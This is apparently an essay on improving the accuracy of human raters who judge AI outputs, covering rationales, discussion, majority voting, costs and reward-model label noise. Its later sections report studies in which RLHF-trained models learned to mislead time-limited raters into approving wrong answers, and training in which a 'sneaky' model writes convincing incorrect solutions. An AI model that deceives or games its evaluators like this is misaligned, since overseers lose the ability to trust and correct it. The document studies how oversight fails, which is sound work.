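Suppose two raters reject an answer that wrongly gives the height of the Leaning Tower of Pisa as nine storeys. The first writes, "The other answer is clearer and more detailed." The second quotes the sentence about nine storeys and links to a page that gives the correct number, eight. Both chose correctly, but only the second had to look for evidence. A reviewer could also confirm the second rater's verdict in a few seconds. The first rater's comment is harder to check because it would fit almost any pair in which one answer is longer.

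A rater may pick an answer for its tone and make up a reason afterwards. Having to give a reason would then take up time without changing the verdict.

Having to justify themselves makes people think harder in some circumstances but not others. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of experiments by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, concluded that people are most self-critical when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience that is well informed, cares about accuracy, and has views they don't know. If people know the audience's views, they tend to move towards them. If they have already committed themselves to an opinion, they tend to defend it.

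Raters should therefore be told before they read the answers that they will have to explain their choice, and the rating form shouldn't hint at which answer the company prefers. If raters learn this only after voting, they are mostly being asked to defend a choice they have already made.

### Copying out the evidence

McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, tested a strict kind of rationale. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a search query, a description of what the searcher wanted and a web page, then rated the page's relevance on a four-point scale. In one of the two versions of the task, they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support their rating. The researchers collected five judgments per page for 700 pages in each version. The gold labels came from TREC, a long-running US programme for evaluating search engines.

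Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, analysed the same experiment in more detail. When they reduced the ratings to "relevant" or "not relevant", accuracy was as follows:

| | Rating only | Rating and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 65% | 80% |
| Majority vote of five workers | 84% | 92% |

The researchers ignored the excerpts when they calculated these figures, so the improvement must come from the requirement to supply one.

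The size of the improvement is less certain because the figures for ratings without reasons are hard to reconcile. If five workers are each right 65% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote should be right about 76% of the time, but the reported figure is 84%. The researchers combined the votes on the four-point scale before reducing them to two categories, which could explain part of the difference. Even if the 15-point gain for single workers is too high, requiring reasons halved the errors that remained after a majority vote, from 16% to 8%.

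Requiring an excerpt also added little time for experienced workers. Those who had completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without. Newcomers needed more practice to reach that speed when they had to supply excerpts. Kutlu and colleagues suggest that experienced workers look for a supporting passage anyway, so copying it adds hardly any work. But if most of them were already looking for a passage, it's hard to see why the requirement made them so much more accurate.

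Another possibility is that the requirement changed who did the work. Both versions paid five cents per page, so people who wanted to click through quickly had good reason to avoid the one that required excerpts. Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that equal pay may have led some people to avoid, abandon or rush the longer task. In the 43% of the data that remained after a data loss, the requirement raised accuracy from 63% to 78.5% among experienced workers and from 61.5% to 74.7% among inexperienced ones. A larger share of experienced workers therefore doesn't explain the gain, but a larger share of conscientious ones could explain part of it. Driving away careless raters is useful too, though it would help less at a company whose raters are already careful.

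Raters would usually need longer to find evidence for AI answers. McDonnell's workers only had to look at the page in front of them, but the evidence that an AI answer is false is often on another page that the rater has to find. For a program, the best rationale might be an input on which it fails, such as `"aa_bb_cc"` for the faulty underscore program. Finding such a page or input takes more than two extra seconds, but it requires the kind of check that raters often skip.

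### Verdicts that no excerpt can prove

As with Ought's film reviews, a quotation can't show that something is absent. Workers who marked a page as irrelevant most often quoted a passage summarising its main content, and some typed "N/A".

A rater can quote a false sentence to show that an AI answer is wrong, but no quotation can show that an answer has no errors. An organiser might therefore require reasons only for rejecting an answer, but accepting would then be quicker, and raters would probably accept more answers, both right and wrong. Kutlu and colleagues considered the opposite rule for relevance judgments, requiring excerpts only for relevant pages, and decided against it partly because it might push workers towards the verdict that took less effort.

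Pairwise comparisons reduce this problem because a rater can support either choice by quoting a mistake in the losing answer. If neither answer contains a mistake, the form should let the rater say so instead of making them invent one.

Free-text reasons may work less well than excerpts. Kutlu and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Chang and others in which workers labelled images and wrote justifications where they disagreed with other workers. Collecting the justifications did not by itself make the labels more accurate. Kutlu's team thinks excerpts make workers feel more accountable because excerpts are easier to check. A program can confirm that a quoted sentence appears on a page, but it can't easily determine whether a comment like "this looks right" reflects any thought. But the two studies used different tasks, so the form of the rationale may not explain the difference.

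### Using one rater's reasons to check another's verdict

A rationale can also improve the final label by giving a second person something to check. In another version of McDonnell's task, one worker rated the page and supplied an excerpt, and reviewers then saw the page, the rating and the excerpt. One worker marked a page as "Definitely Not Relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, but quoted a passage about dogs that needed new homes, and the reviewer corrected the rating. With one worker and four reviewers, the majority verdict was right 96% of the time, compared with 92% for five workers who each supplied an excerpt independently.

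The researchers also used a program to discard workers' ratings if the passages they quoted were very different from those others chose for the same page. This raised accuracy from 92% to as much as 96%. But Kutlu and colleagues report that the same filters lowered accuracy in a later study, so this is a risky way to screen raters.

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) had some workers justify their answers, then showed the justifications to workers who had answered differently and let them change their answers. The task was to decide whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a certain place, according to rules that were easy to misapply. For example, a sentence about Botswana's president counted as evidence that he had lived in Botswana, but working somewhere didn't count as living there.

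In an early version, almost as many people gave up a right answer because of a bad argument as corrected a wrong one because of a good argument. When the researchers selected workers whose practice explanations scored as more complex on a readability formula, showing them arguments raised individual accuracy from 58% to 78%. The selection was therefore important to the result, and complex writing probably wouldn't identify good reasoners on every task. Showing people arguments for both sides before their first judgment didn't help.

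### Does discussion work better than a single argument?

In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) put pairs of workers who disagreed into a live text chat. They compared this with their own version of MicroTalk, in which workers read a single opposing argument. Workers in both groups had passed a training quiz, and the 23 questions were difficult ones, mostly from Drapeau's study. Discussion raised individual accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, while reading an opposing argument raised it by 6.8.

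The 16.7-point gain came when workers in the discussion group argued with someone who disagreed. They had already written a justification for each initial answer, so writing reasons can't explain the gain. In a chat, a worker can point out the exact rule the other person has misread, whereas a prepared argument may address a mistake the reader never made.

The groups were small, with 38 people in discussions and 12 reading single arguments, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Discussions took each worker an average of 225 seconds, compared with 14 seconds for reconsidering after one argument. Workers who had joined discussions answered 73.9% of later questions correctly on their own, compared with 66.7% for workers who had seen no arguments. This difference wasn't statistically significant, so discussion may have corrected particular answers without making people better raters.

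Chen and colleagues reported an even larger gain on a word puzzle, with individual accuracy rising from 66.7% to 98.8% among 12 people. In a practice example, players choose between "business", "card" and "knot". The answer must relate to "suit" or "tie" but not to "corporation" or "speed". All three words relate to "suit" or "tie", but "business" also relates to "corporation", and a knot is a unit of speed, so "card" is best. A player may overlook the nautical meaning of "knot" but will probably accept it at once when another player mentions it.

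Discussion should help most with mistakes that are hard to notice but easy to recognise once pointed out, such as a false claim that one rater has already looked up. But if neither rater knows whether two drugs interact, the more confident one may win the argument whether or not they are right.

Schaekermann et al. (2018) note that earlier researchers studying argument among crowdworkers mostly assumed that every disagreement could be resolved. That assumption fails when raters differ in taste, so organisers should probably limit discussion to disagreements about correctness.

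### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

Raters often see reasons that an AI wrote, either in the answer itself or in a separate explanation. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested how much these reasons influence people, even on common-sense questions. They took the right answer and one wrong answer to each of 100 questions, and had GPT-4o write an argument for and an argument against each answer. Five people then rated each answer's plausibility from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely") in each condition.

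The table averages results from the study's two question sets. The gap between right and wrong answers is calculated from the study's figures.

| Argument shown | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| For the answer | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Against the answer | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Raters found wrong answers more plausible when they saw arguments for them, and right answers much less plausible when they saw arguments against them. A right answer with an argument against it scored only slightly higher than a wrong answer with an argument for it (3.00 vs. 2.84). The gap between right and wrong answers was smaller in every condition with arguments, including the one that gave both sides.

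Oddly, people also rated correct answers as less plausible when they saw an argument for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious.

The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so some of the difference between the first row and the others could reflect different raters. But the other rows come from a single study, in which wrong answers scored 0.93 points higher with an argument for them than with one against. The arguments clearly affected people's ratings, much as wrong AI explanations misled people who were checking facts.

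These participants read reasons but didn't write any, so the results aren't evidence against requiring raters to give reasons. They do suggest a risk in showing those reasons to a second reviewer, who may find a wrong verdict more convincing after reading the argument for it before checking the answer. If the reviewer judged the answer first, the second opinion would stay independent, but the reviewer would lose some of the time saved by knowing where to look.

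### Does it help to think before using AI?

If AI arguments can sway people, it might help if they first work out their own view. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea with 398 people. Participants wrote an essay about the four-day working week using summaries of four sources. Then, without AI help, they judged eight short AI-written passages about the same sources. Half of the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion that it didn't support.

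One group wrote without AI, and another had a standard chatbot from the start. In the "Engage-to-Unlock" group, the chatbot could discuss the task at first, but it would not write text for participants until their draft contained a position and at least one argument for it. A fourth group had the same restriction, but it ended after the same delay as for someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group, regardless of what the participant had written.

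Having to develop an argument first did not make people significantly more accurate. Accuracy on the passages ranged from about 62% to 66% across the four groups. People identified 779 of the 1,592 flawed passages they saw (49%).

However, the Engage-to-Unlock group judged the passages faster, in 17.4 minutes, compared with 22.2 for the standard chatbot group and 20.3 for the group with the copied delay. Its accuracy per minute was therefore significantly higher than the standard chatbot group's (p = 0.0003) but not significantly higher than the delay group's (p = 0.29), so the apparent advantage over the standard chatbot may come largely from having to wait.

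The faster judging also didn't save time overall. The Engage-to-Unlock group spent nearly five minutes longer on the essay than the standard chatbot group, and both groups took about 45 minutes in total. A rater who judged many answers about the same sources might eventually recover those five minutes, but one who changed topics each time wouldn't.

The comparison with the delay group is also imprecise. Su and colleagues recruited that group separately, and a timer fault meant that 14 of its 94 members never got the unrestricted chatbot as planned. The study doesn't test the effect of requiring rationales, because all the groups judged the passages on the same form. It only shows that thinking through a subject beforehand may make people faster at checking claims about it.

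### When explaining a preference makes it worse

The best-known evidence against asking for reasons comes from *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991). In one study, 49 college students rated brands of strawberry jam. Those who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert ratings than those who didn't. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Students who analysed their reasons or evaluated every feature of every course made choices that agreed less with expert opinion than students who did neither.

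Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria. Someone who likes a jam for its overall flavour may find it easier to write about how runny it is, and then start to care too much about runniness. Evaluating every feature seems instead to have made all the options look more alike. Long rating forms may have the same effect, since they also ask people to consider many qualities separately.

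A change of mind isn't necessarily a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) grant that people's new attitudes might be better informed and less impulsive, but argue that the change can do harm. Expert ratings of jam are also a weaker standard of accuracy than an answer key.

The same problem seems less likely when raters judge correctness. If an answer gives the wrong date for a treaty, the mistake is easy to describe and matters to the verdict. But a rater who can't find a factual error may still have to give a reason, and "more detailed" or "better organised" will be the easiest to give. Giving such a reason may lead the rater to put more weight on length and layout than before.

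An expert, such as an experienced lawyer, may sense that an argument is weak before being able to explain why. A form that accepts only reasons the lawyer can state immediately could push them towards smaller faults that are easier to describe. Letting the lawyer enter "I can't yet say why" as a temporary reason, then look more closely, might preserve a correct first impression.

None of these studies randomly assigned people to give reasons or not while comparing AI outputs, and then scored their preferences against gold labels. McDonnell's experiment is the closest, and it makes it plausible that quoting evidence improves accuracy. A proper test should include one group that writes free comments and another that quotes the disputed claim and a source, because writing free comments could make raters less accurate than giving no reasons.

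## Which change buys the most accuracy for its cost?

The usual remedy for unreliable judgments is to collect several per item and take the majority verdict. This works well against careless errors but can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes, whereas better evaluation conditions sometimes can. In the published figures, the most efficient changes are ones that add almost no time, such as having raters quote their evidence or giving them a well-chosen test. Long checks with tools are much more expensive and make most sense for items that quick raters consistently get wrong.

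### What a majority vote can fix

Suppose raters pick the right answer from a pair 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority of five raters is right whenever at least three of them are, which has a probability of

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84.$$

Lapses of attention produce errors that are roughly independent between raters. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a rater who either judges a pair carefully or flips a coin. If such a rater judged 40% of pairs carefully, always correctly, and guessed on the rest, they would be right 70% of the time. Several raters like this would guess wrong on the same pair only by chance, so combining their votes can correct individual errors.

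Suppose instead that every rater is wrong on the same 20% of pairs, perhaps because the wrong answer cites a convincing source, and right 87.5% of the time on the rest. One rater is still right 70% of the time (0.8 × 0.875), but a majority vote of five is right only 79% of the time, and adding more raters can't raise accuracy above 80%.

| Raters per pair | Independent mistakes | 20% of pairs fool everyone |
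|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% |

The level of agreement between raters makes the results in the right-hand column look better than they are. Two raters would agree on 58% of pairs if their mistakes were independent, and on 82.5% if a fifth of the pairs misled every rater. An organiser who judged quality by agreement would therefore prefer the raters whose mistakes are harder to fix.

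Real raters can be close to the right-hand column. Jain's crowdworkers were right about 75.1% of sentences individually and 80.6% by majority vote. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The figures fit a simple model in which all raters got the same 19% of sentences wrong and were each right about 93% of the time on the rest. Real sentences won't divide so neatly, and a few of the gold labels may be wrong, but it's hard to explain a nine-point shortfall without a lot of shared error.

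Panels of AI judges can also share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best single model was right 90.5% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right only 84.3% of the time, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

Better conditions can raise the maximum accuracy that adding raters can achieve. If a search tool and the time to use it let raters judge half of the misleading pairs as well as they judge ordinary ones, a single rater would be right 79% of the time, as often as five raters without the tool. Five raters with the tool would be right 89% of the time. But a change in conditions can also lead raters to make the same mistakes. Si's participants were right only 35% of the time when ChatGPT's explanation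 was wrong, and since they all read the same explanation, extra votes would have made the wrong verdict more likely.

### How many quick judgments is a careful one worth?

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, works out how many votes it takes to show that people prefer one model to another. If they choose the better-liked model with probability $\tfrac12 + \delta$, then $\delta$ is the preference margin. To have a 90% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

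$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

votes, not counting ties. A model that wins 60% of votes needs 263 of them, one that wins 56% needs 731, and one that wins 52% needs almost 6,600. An inconclusive comparison therefore often means that there were too few votes, not that the models are equally good.

Small margins are common. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers from anonymous chatbots, 6 of the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes (17.6%) had a margin of 10 points or less. On BigCodeArena, where users can run the code before voting, 27 of 66 pairs (41%) did. This suggests that close comparisons still occur when users can run the code. It doesn't show that code is harder to judge than chat, because the BigCodeArena figure includes pairs with as few as ten votes, which give only a very rough estimate.

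Lee's formula is about what people prefer, but we can extend it to cover mistakes about correctness. Suppose one model gives the better answer to a share $\tfrac12 + \delta$ of prompts, and raters recognise the better answer with probability $p$, making their mistakes at random. The share of votes for that model is then

$$p\left(\tfrac12+\delta\right) + (1-p)\left(\tfrac12-\delta\right) = \tfrac12 + (2p-1)\,\delta.$$

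If a rater is right with probability $p$, mistakes multiply the margin by $2p-1$, so each judgment is worth $(2p-1)^2$ of an error-free one. That is 0.16 for a rater who is right 70% of the time and 0.64 for one who is right 90% of the time. One judgment from the 90% rater is therefore worth four from the 70% rater, and is more efficient if it takes less than four times as long.

The table applies this to a budget of 6,000 rater minutes, or 100 hours. The times are based on published figures. Hosking's crowdworkers had a little under three minutes per pair, and the annotators of Cheems, a Chinese preference dataset, averaged 12 minutes per comparison. The accuracies and the independence of the mistakes are assumptions.

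| Plan | Minutes per pair | Pairs judged | Accuracy | Worth in error-free judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quick rater | 3 | 2,000 | 70% | 320 |
| Five quick raters, majority vote | 15 | 400 | 84% | 182 |
| One careful rater | 12 | 500 | 80% | 180 |
| One careful rater | 12 | 500 | 90% | 320 |
| One careful rater | 12 | 500 | 95% | 405 |

At these prices, careful rating has to be 90% accurate to break even with quick rating. This comparison somewhat understates the value of careful rating, because the Cheems annotators compared three answers at a time, and ranking three answers gives up to three pairwise judgments. If each ranking were worth two separate comparisons, careful rating would break even at 78% accuracy.

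In this calculation, five votes are worth much more on five different pairs than on the same pair. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found something similar for labels of people's emotions. Spreading a fixed budget across many items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 of its comparisons, and the second extra label on an item improved predictions only about a third as much as the first. But repeated votes make more sense if an organiser has only 400 pairs, or needs each verdict to be right because it will serve as a gold label.

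The calculation changes when quick raters make the same mistakes, because extra labels then only reinforce the wrong preference in the reward model. Suppose quick raters are right about some kind of misleading pair only 30% of the time, and careful raters 60%. Even a modest number of careful labels will favor the correct answer overall, while quick labels aren't worth buying at any price.

### Which changes are cheap?

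Requiring McDonnell's crowdworkers to quote a passage raised their accuracy from 65% to 80% and added only two seconds per judgment for experienced workers. By the formula above, each judgment became worth four times as much for about 7% more time. If accuracy actually started at 70%, which would fit the reported majority votes better, each judgment still became worth more than twice as much. No other change with published times seems to improve accuracy as much for the time it adds, although some of the gain may have come from careless workers avoiding the task.

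With ready-made tests, the programmers in Fakhoury's experiment more than doubled their accuracy and took slightly less time on average. That doesn't count the work of producing the tests, but a language model can write them cheaply. By contrast, Yang's lawyers took more than twice as long with a detailed rubric as when they chose the better of two versions, and they matched the intended order less often.

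Accuracy per minute can be misleading, though. By the formula, ChatGPT's explanations were almost three times as good per minute as Wikipedia paragraphs for the people in Si's experiment. But the formula assumes that people make mistakes independently, and people who had the explanations tended to repeat ChatGPT's mistakes. Training a model on these judgments would pass on some of those mistakes.

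### Label quality and quantity in reward models

Simulations suggest that reward models can tolerate many random labeling errors if they have enough data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained models on 300,000 simulated comparisons, 33.6% of which had the wrong label. The results followed the same general trend as with clean labels, though less closely. The paper's theory predicts that noisy labels require more comparisons before the trend appears.

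*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of a reward model's training labels with random ones, and the model scored 0.757 and 0.629 on two standard tests. With all the labels random, it scored 0.532 and 0.452. Safety judgments held up well, but reasoning and difficult chat questions suffered more. The loss on reasoning matters because raters' mistakes there are most likely to concern correctness.

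Random errors are easier to handle than real mistakes, which cluster on particular kinds of items, as *CleanRM* (2026) points out. Judges can easily mark down an answer that ignores an explicit instruction, but their judgments vary more when they choose between a practical answer and a sympathetic one. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that noisy labels are pervasive in public preference datasets, whatever the source of the labels. On questions of taste, though, it isn't always clear what counts as a wrong label.

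Some studies with real labels have found that a smaller set of good labels beats a larger set of poor ones. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 45,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, on 110,000 labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, or on both. Training on the human votes alone gave the best result.

The cheap labels became useful once the researchers had a small, carefully chosen set of trusted comparisons to help weight them. Their method weights each training example, trains a reward model, measures how well it does on the trusted set, and adjusts the weights to improve that result. With this method, human and AI labels together worked better than either alone. When trusted comparisons on science, maths and coding were limited, setting aside 250 to adjust the weights and training on the rest worked better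 than training on all of them, whatever the total number. A few hundred careful judgments may therefore be more useful for weighting the quick ones than as extra training data.

*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results for two reward models, one trained on 37,618 human comparisons and the other on 332,370 comparisons by GPT-4o. On the two parts of the paper's own test, the human-trained model was right 85.2% and 82.3% of the time, and the GPT-4o-trained model 77.8% and 74.3%. The human-trained model had an advantage on this test because people had labelled it by the same process as that model's training data. But it also scored higher on RewardBench, an independent test, with 89.7% against 82.2%. After the researchers filtered the GPT-4o labels with the human-trained model and corrected a length-related bias, training on them gave 91.7% on RewardBench, better than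 the human labels alone.

Both studies compare people with AI judges, so they don't show how careful people compare with hurried ones. The closest evidence on that is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes how the AI company Skywork filtered and relabelled millions of existing comparisons using human and AI judgments. Adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons to the starting set barely improved the reward model. With filtering, 290,000 comparisons were enough to train a model that beat the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times its size. People fully checked fewer than 500,000 comparisons across the whole project.

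### What careful rating looks like

Wen's team used 29 annotators with bachelor's degrees, who each completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day. They could use any tools to check facts. Two people judged each prompt independently and had to reach 90% agreement. They discussed disagreements using written guidelines, and passed any they couldn't settle up through several teams.

Two more teams then each rechecked 30% of the work, and researchers validated the result. Wen and colleagues regularly slipped comparisons with known answers into the reviewers' work to keep them careful. Later reviewers could also reject judgments that earlier ones had approved.

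Annotators compared about five responses to each prompt in five overlapping groups of three. This could produce contradictions, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A program treated the responses in such a cycle as equally good. On the test set, about 20% of human judgments conflicted with the final rankings, compared with 26% to 32% of GPT-4o's.

Having two people make all five comparisons for each of the 3,260 human-labelled training prompts, at 12 minutes per comparison, would take about 6,500 hours, or 28 working days for the whole team, not counting reviews. The study didn't test leaving out the tools, the second annotator or the reviews, so we can't tell which of them were worth including.

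### Careful checks for selected items

An organiser can save money by using careful raters only where they are likely to change the verdict. In a two-stage process, two raters judge every pair quickly, and a third, with tools and more time, decides the pairs on which they disagree. The table again uses times of 3 minutes for a quick judgment and 12 for a careful one, with an assumed accuracy of about 95% for the careful rater on disputed pairs.

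| | Independent mistakes | 20% of pairs fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in dispute | 42% | 17.5% |
| Minutes per pair | 11.0 | 8.1 |
| Accuracy of two-stage rating | 89% | 78% |
| Accuracy of five quick votes (15 minutes) | 84% | 79% |

In two-stage rating, a careful rater judges only the pairs on which two quick raters disagree. When mistakes are independent, this is cheaper and more accurate than five votes. When everyone misjudges a fifth of the pairs, it is still cheaper, but about 26% of the verdicts the quick raters agree on are wrong. The careful rater never sees these errors, because disagreement can reveal that a quick rater was careless or unsure, but not that both confidently made the same mistake.

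To catch some of these mistakes, the organiser should also send a pair to the careful rater when the verdict depends on something checkable, such as a date, a citation or a program's output, even if the quick raters agree. Pairs whose two answers contradict each other are also worth checking.

Checking a random sample of the undisputed pairs would show an organiser how often raters agree on a wrong verdict. In the example, 825 of the 1,000 pairs would be undisputed. Checking 80 of these would take 16 hours and find about 20 wrong verdicts, provided the careful rater could recognise them.

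Known mistakes can help find similar ones. Liu and colleagues tested their reward model on human-checked pairs and, for each pair it got wrong, retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Language models then relabelled these with the help of human-checked examples. This kind of search can find mistakes in pairs on which quick raters agree, but only if someone has caught a similar mistake before.

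A language model can also choose which labels people should check, although it will miss some errors. *ACT as Human* (2025) used a model to flag doubtful AI-generated labels. When people checked only as many labels as there were errors, enough mistakes remained to make models trained on the labels slightly worse. Increasing the budget for human checks by 10% nearly closed the gap on four of six datasets and narrowed it on the other two.

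The careful rater probably shouldn't see the quick raters' verdicts first. In *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024), people marked solar panels in aerial images. A majority vote of independent annotators was more accurate than one annotator followed by a series of reviewers, who may have hesitated to remove someone else's marks. But the two methods missed objects equally often. McDonnell's reviewers, however, did very well when they saw another worker's rating, perhaps because they could also see the passage meant to support it.

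Concentrating effort doesn't help with every kind of rating. Lee tested whether researchers comparing two models should first look for the types of prompt on which the models differ most, then collect the remaining votes there. In a replay of existing votes, this gave no benefit on Chatbot Arena, where differences were spread thinly over many types of prompt. On MT-Bench, a smaller, fixed set of questions, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference only from 6.7% to 8.1%.

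Organisers can mix gold items into the ordinary work to test whether their chosen process makes raters more accurate. A 90% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80% requires about 390 independent judgments of gold items under each set of conditions. The items must include persuasive wrong answers, because obvious mistakes test only whether raters are paying attention. Their labels must also come from better evidence than the quick raters had, because a label that a few hurried people agreed on may contain the same mistake it is meant to detect.

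### Combining conditions

Some conditions help little without others. For example, a rater might have a sensitivity ceiling of 1 and need one minute to read an answer. Web search might raise the ceiling to 2 but add a minute before the rater learned anything. At a checking rate of 0.5 per minute, as in the earlier example of a speed–accuracy curve, accuracy on single answers would be as follows.

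| | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | 58% | 69% |
| With search | 50% | 84% |

Search makes raters with two minutes per answer less accurate, because their time runs out just as the results appear. More time alone adds 11 points of accuracy, and more time together with search adds 26. A company that tested search only under the two-minute limit would wrongly conclude that it was useless.

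Few experiments have tested such combinations. Jain's team combined quotations with a bonus for accuracy. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* combined sources with explanations, but the explanations cancelled much of the sources' benefit. Liu and colleagues ran the fullest test. They had the same annotators check comparisons in three ways and trained a reward model on each set of results. The scores below are averages over several standard tests.

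| What annotators had | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| No new human checks | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and how to judge it | 72.1 |
| Also a strict protocol, web search and AI assistants | 74.2 |

The annotators checked a different set of comparisons each time, so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. Before these checks, reward models trained on the three sets had scored within 0.6 points of each other. Differences between the sets could explain most of the 0.7-point gain from the notes, but the further 2.1 points from the protocol and tools are much harder to explain that way.

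This result is good evidence that better conditions together produce more useful labels, but it measures the reward model's performance, not the annotators' accuracy. It also doesn't show whether the gain came from the search engine, the stricter rules or the AI assistants, whose mistakes the annotators may have copied. Over the whole project, a judgment took between 10 seconds and five minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70. Without separate figures for the three set-ups, we can't calculate what the extra 2.1 points cost.

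## When do better conditions stop being enough?

More time, better tools and stricter rules can bring raters closer to their best judgment, but even that may not be good enough. A rater may lack the knowledge to recognise a mistake, or the work may be too long to check. On very hard questions, even the gold label may be wrong. How easily people can judge an output also depends on how the developer trained the model, and that training can change while the rating form stays the same.

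### Same conditions, different model

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues kept the rating conditions constant and changed the model. They trained small language models with RLHF and asked raters to judge outputs from before and after the training. The models were versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder that are long out of date, so the results don't describe current models.

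Wen and colleagues hired 45 people to judge answers about long passages and 20 to judge programs. After a training round, they dropped those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model, which left 35 and 10. The 35 were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes per answer. The 10 were students with experience of Python, who had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on an answer and $1.50 for a wrong one. A confident verdict on a program earned $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong.

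These raters had more skill and motivation than most crowdworkers, but they still did much worse after the models' training.

| Task | Error rate before | Error rate after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model based on public chatbot votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
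| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison is fair. Raters approved more of the outputs after training, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, raters were wrong more often after training than if they had tossed a coin. If every rater had the same 58.5% chance of error on every question, a majority vote of five would be right only 34% of the time, so hiring more raters would make the verdicts worse.

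Less effort doesn't explain the drop. Raters on the question task used their full three minutes both before and after. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for at least 71% of individual raters in each of the three set-ups, so the drop wasn't limited to a few gullible people.

But Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time or the tools, so we don't know how much more of either would have helped. Reading one of the passages takes about 15 minutes, and both groups used nearly all the time they had, so a longer limit might have prevented many of the false positives. Well-chosen tests might have helped the programmers even though they could already run code, as they helped people in Fakhoury's experiment who could do the same. The study shows that these conditions became less adequate when the model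 changed, but it doesn't show that no conditions would have been adequate.

In a follow-up on 160 of the questions in each task, Wen and colleagues trained the models on the gold labels instead of on predicted approval. The models gave correct outputs more often, and the false positive rate rose much less. The problem therefore seems to have come mainly from the score used in training.

### How far does that result generalise?

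Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training set-up exaggerated the effect. They found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the story at all, so it had no basis for scoring correct answers higher.

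In a rerun of one of the two question-answering set-ups with a newer model and the full stories, the model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Another rerun kept the newer model but restored the original faults, including the missing text. The model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose, unlike the original model's. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result.

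*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because people with limited time can't check long articles either.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. Their criticisms weaken the inference from these models to RLHF in general, but they don't overturn the study's central result that screened, well-paid people judged this set of outputs badly. Their rerun also gives some support for improving the conditions of judgment, since the model became more accurate when the scorer could see the story. However, the model could also see the whole story in that run, so the better-informed scoring may explain only part of the improvement.

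### Making the answers easier to check

Developers can also change the output to suit the rater. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tested this at OpenAI with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to reach the right final answer. Its solutions became longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, they were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

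Seventy-five contractors then judged solutions from different stages of training, with a strict limit of 45 seconds per solution. They saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions and gave almost 16,000 verdicts. They were less accurate on solutions from the model trained for correctness alone than on solutions from the original model, and they took longer to reach a correct verdict. Accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where a check is most useful.

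To address this, the researchers also trained the larger model to write solutions that are easy to check. A much smaller model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger model earned a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then trained a new verifier on the latest solutions and repeated the process for several rounds.

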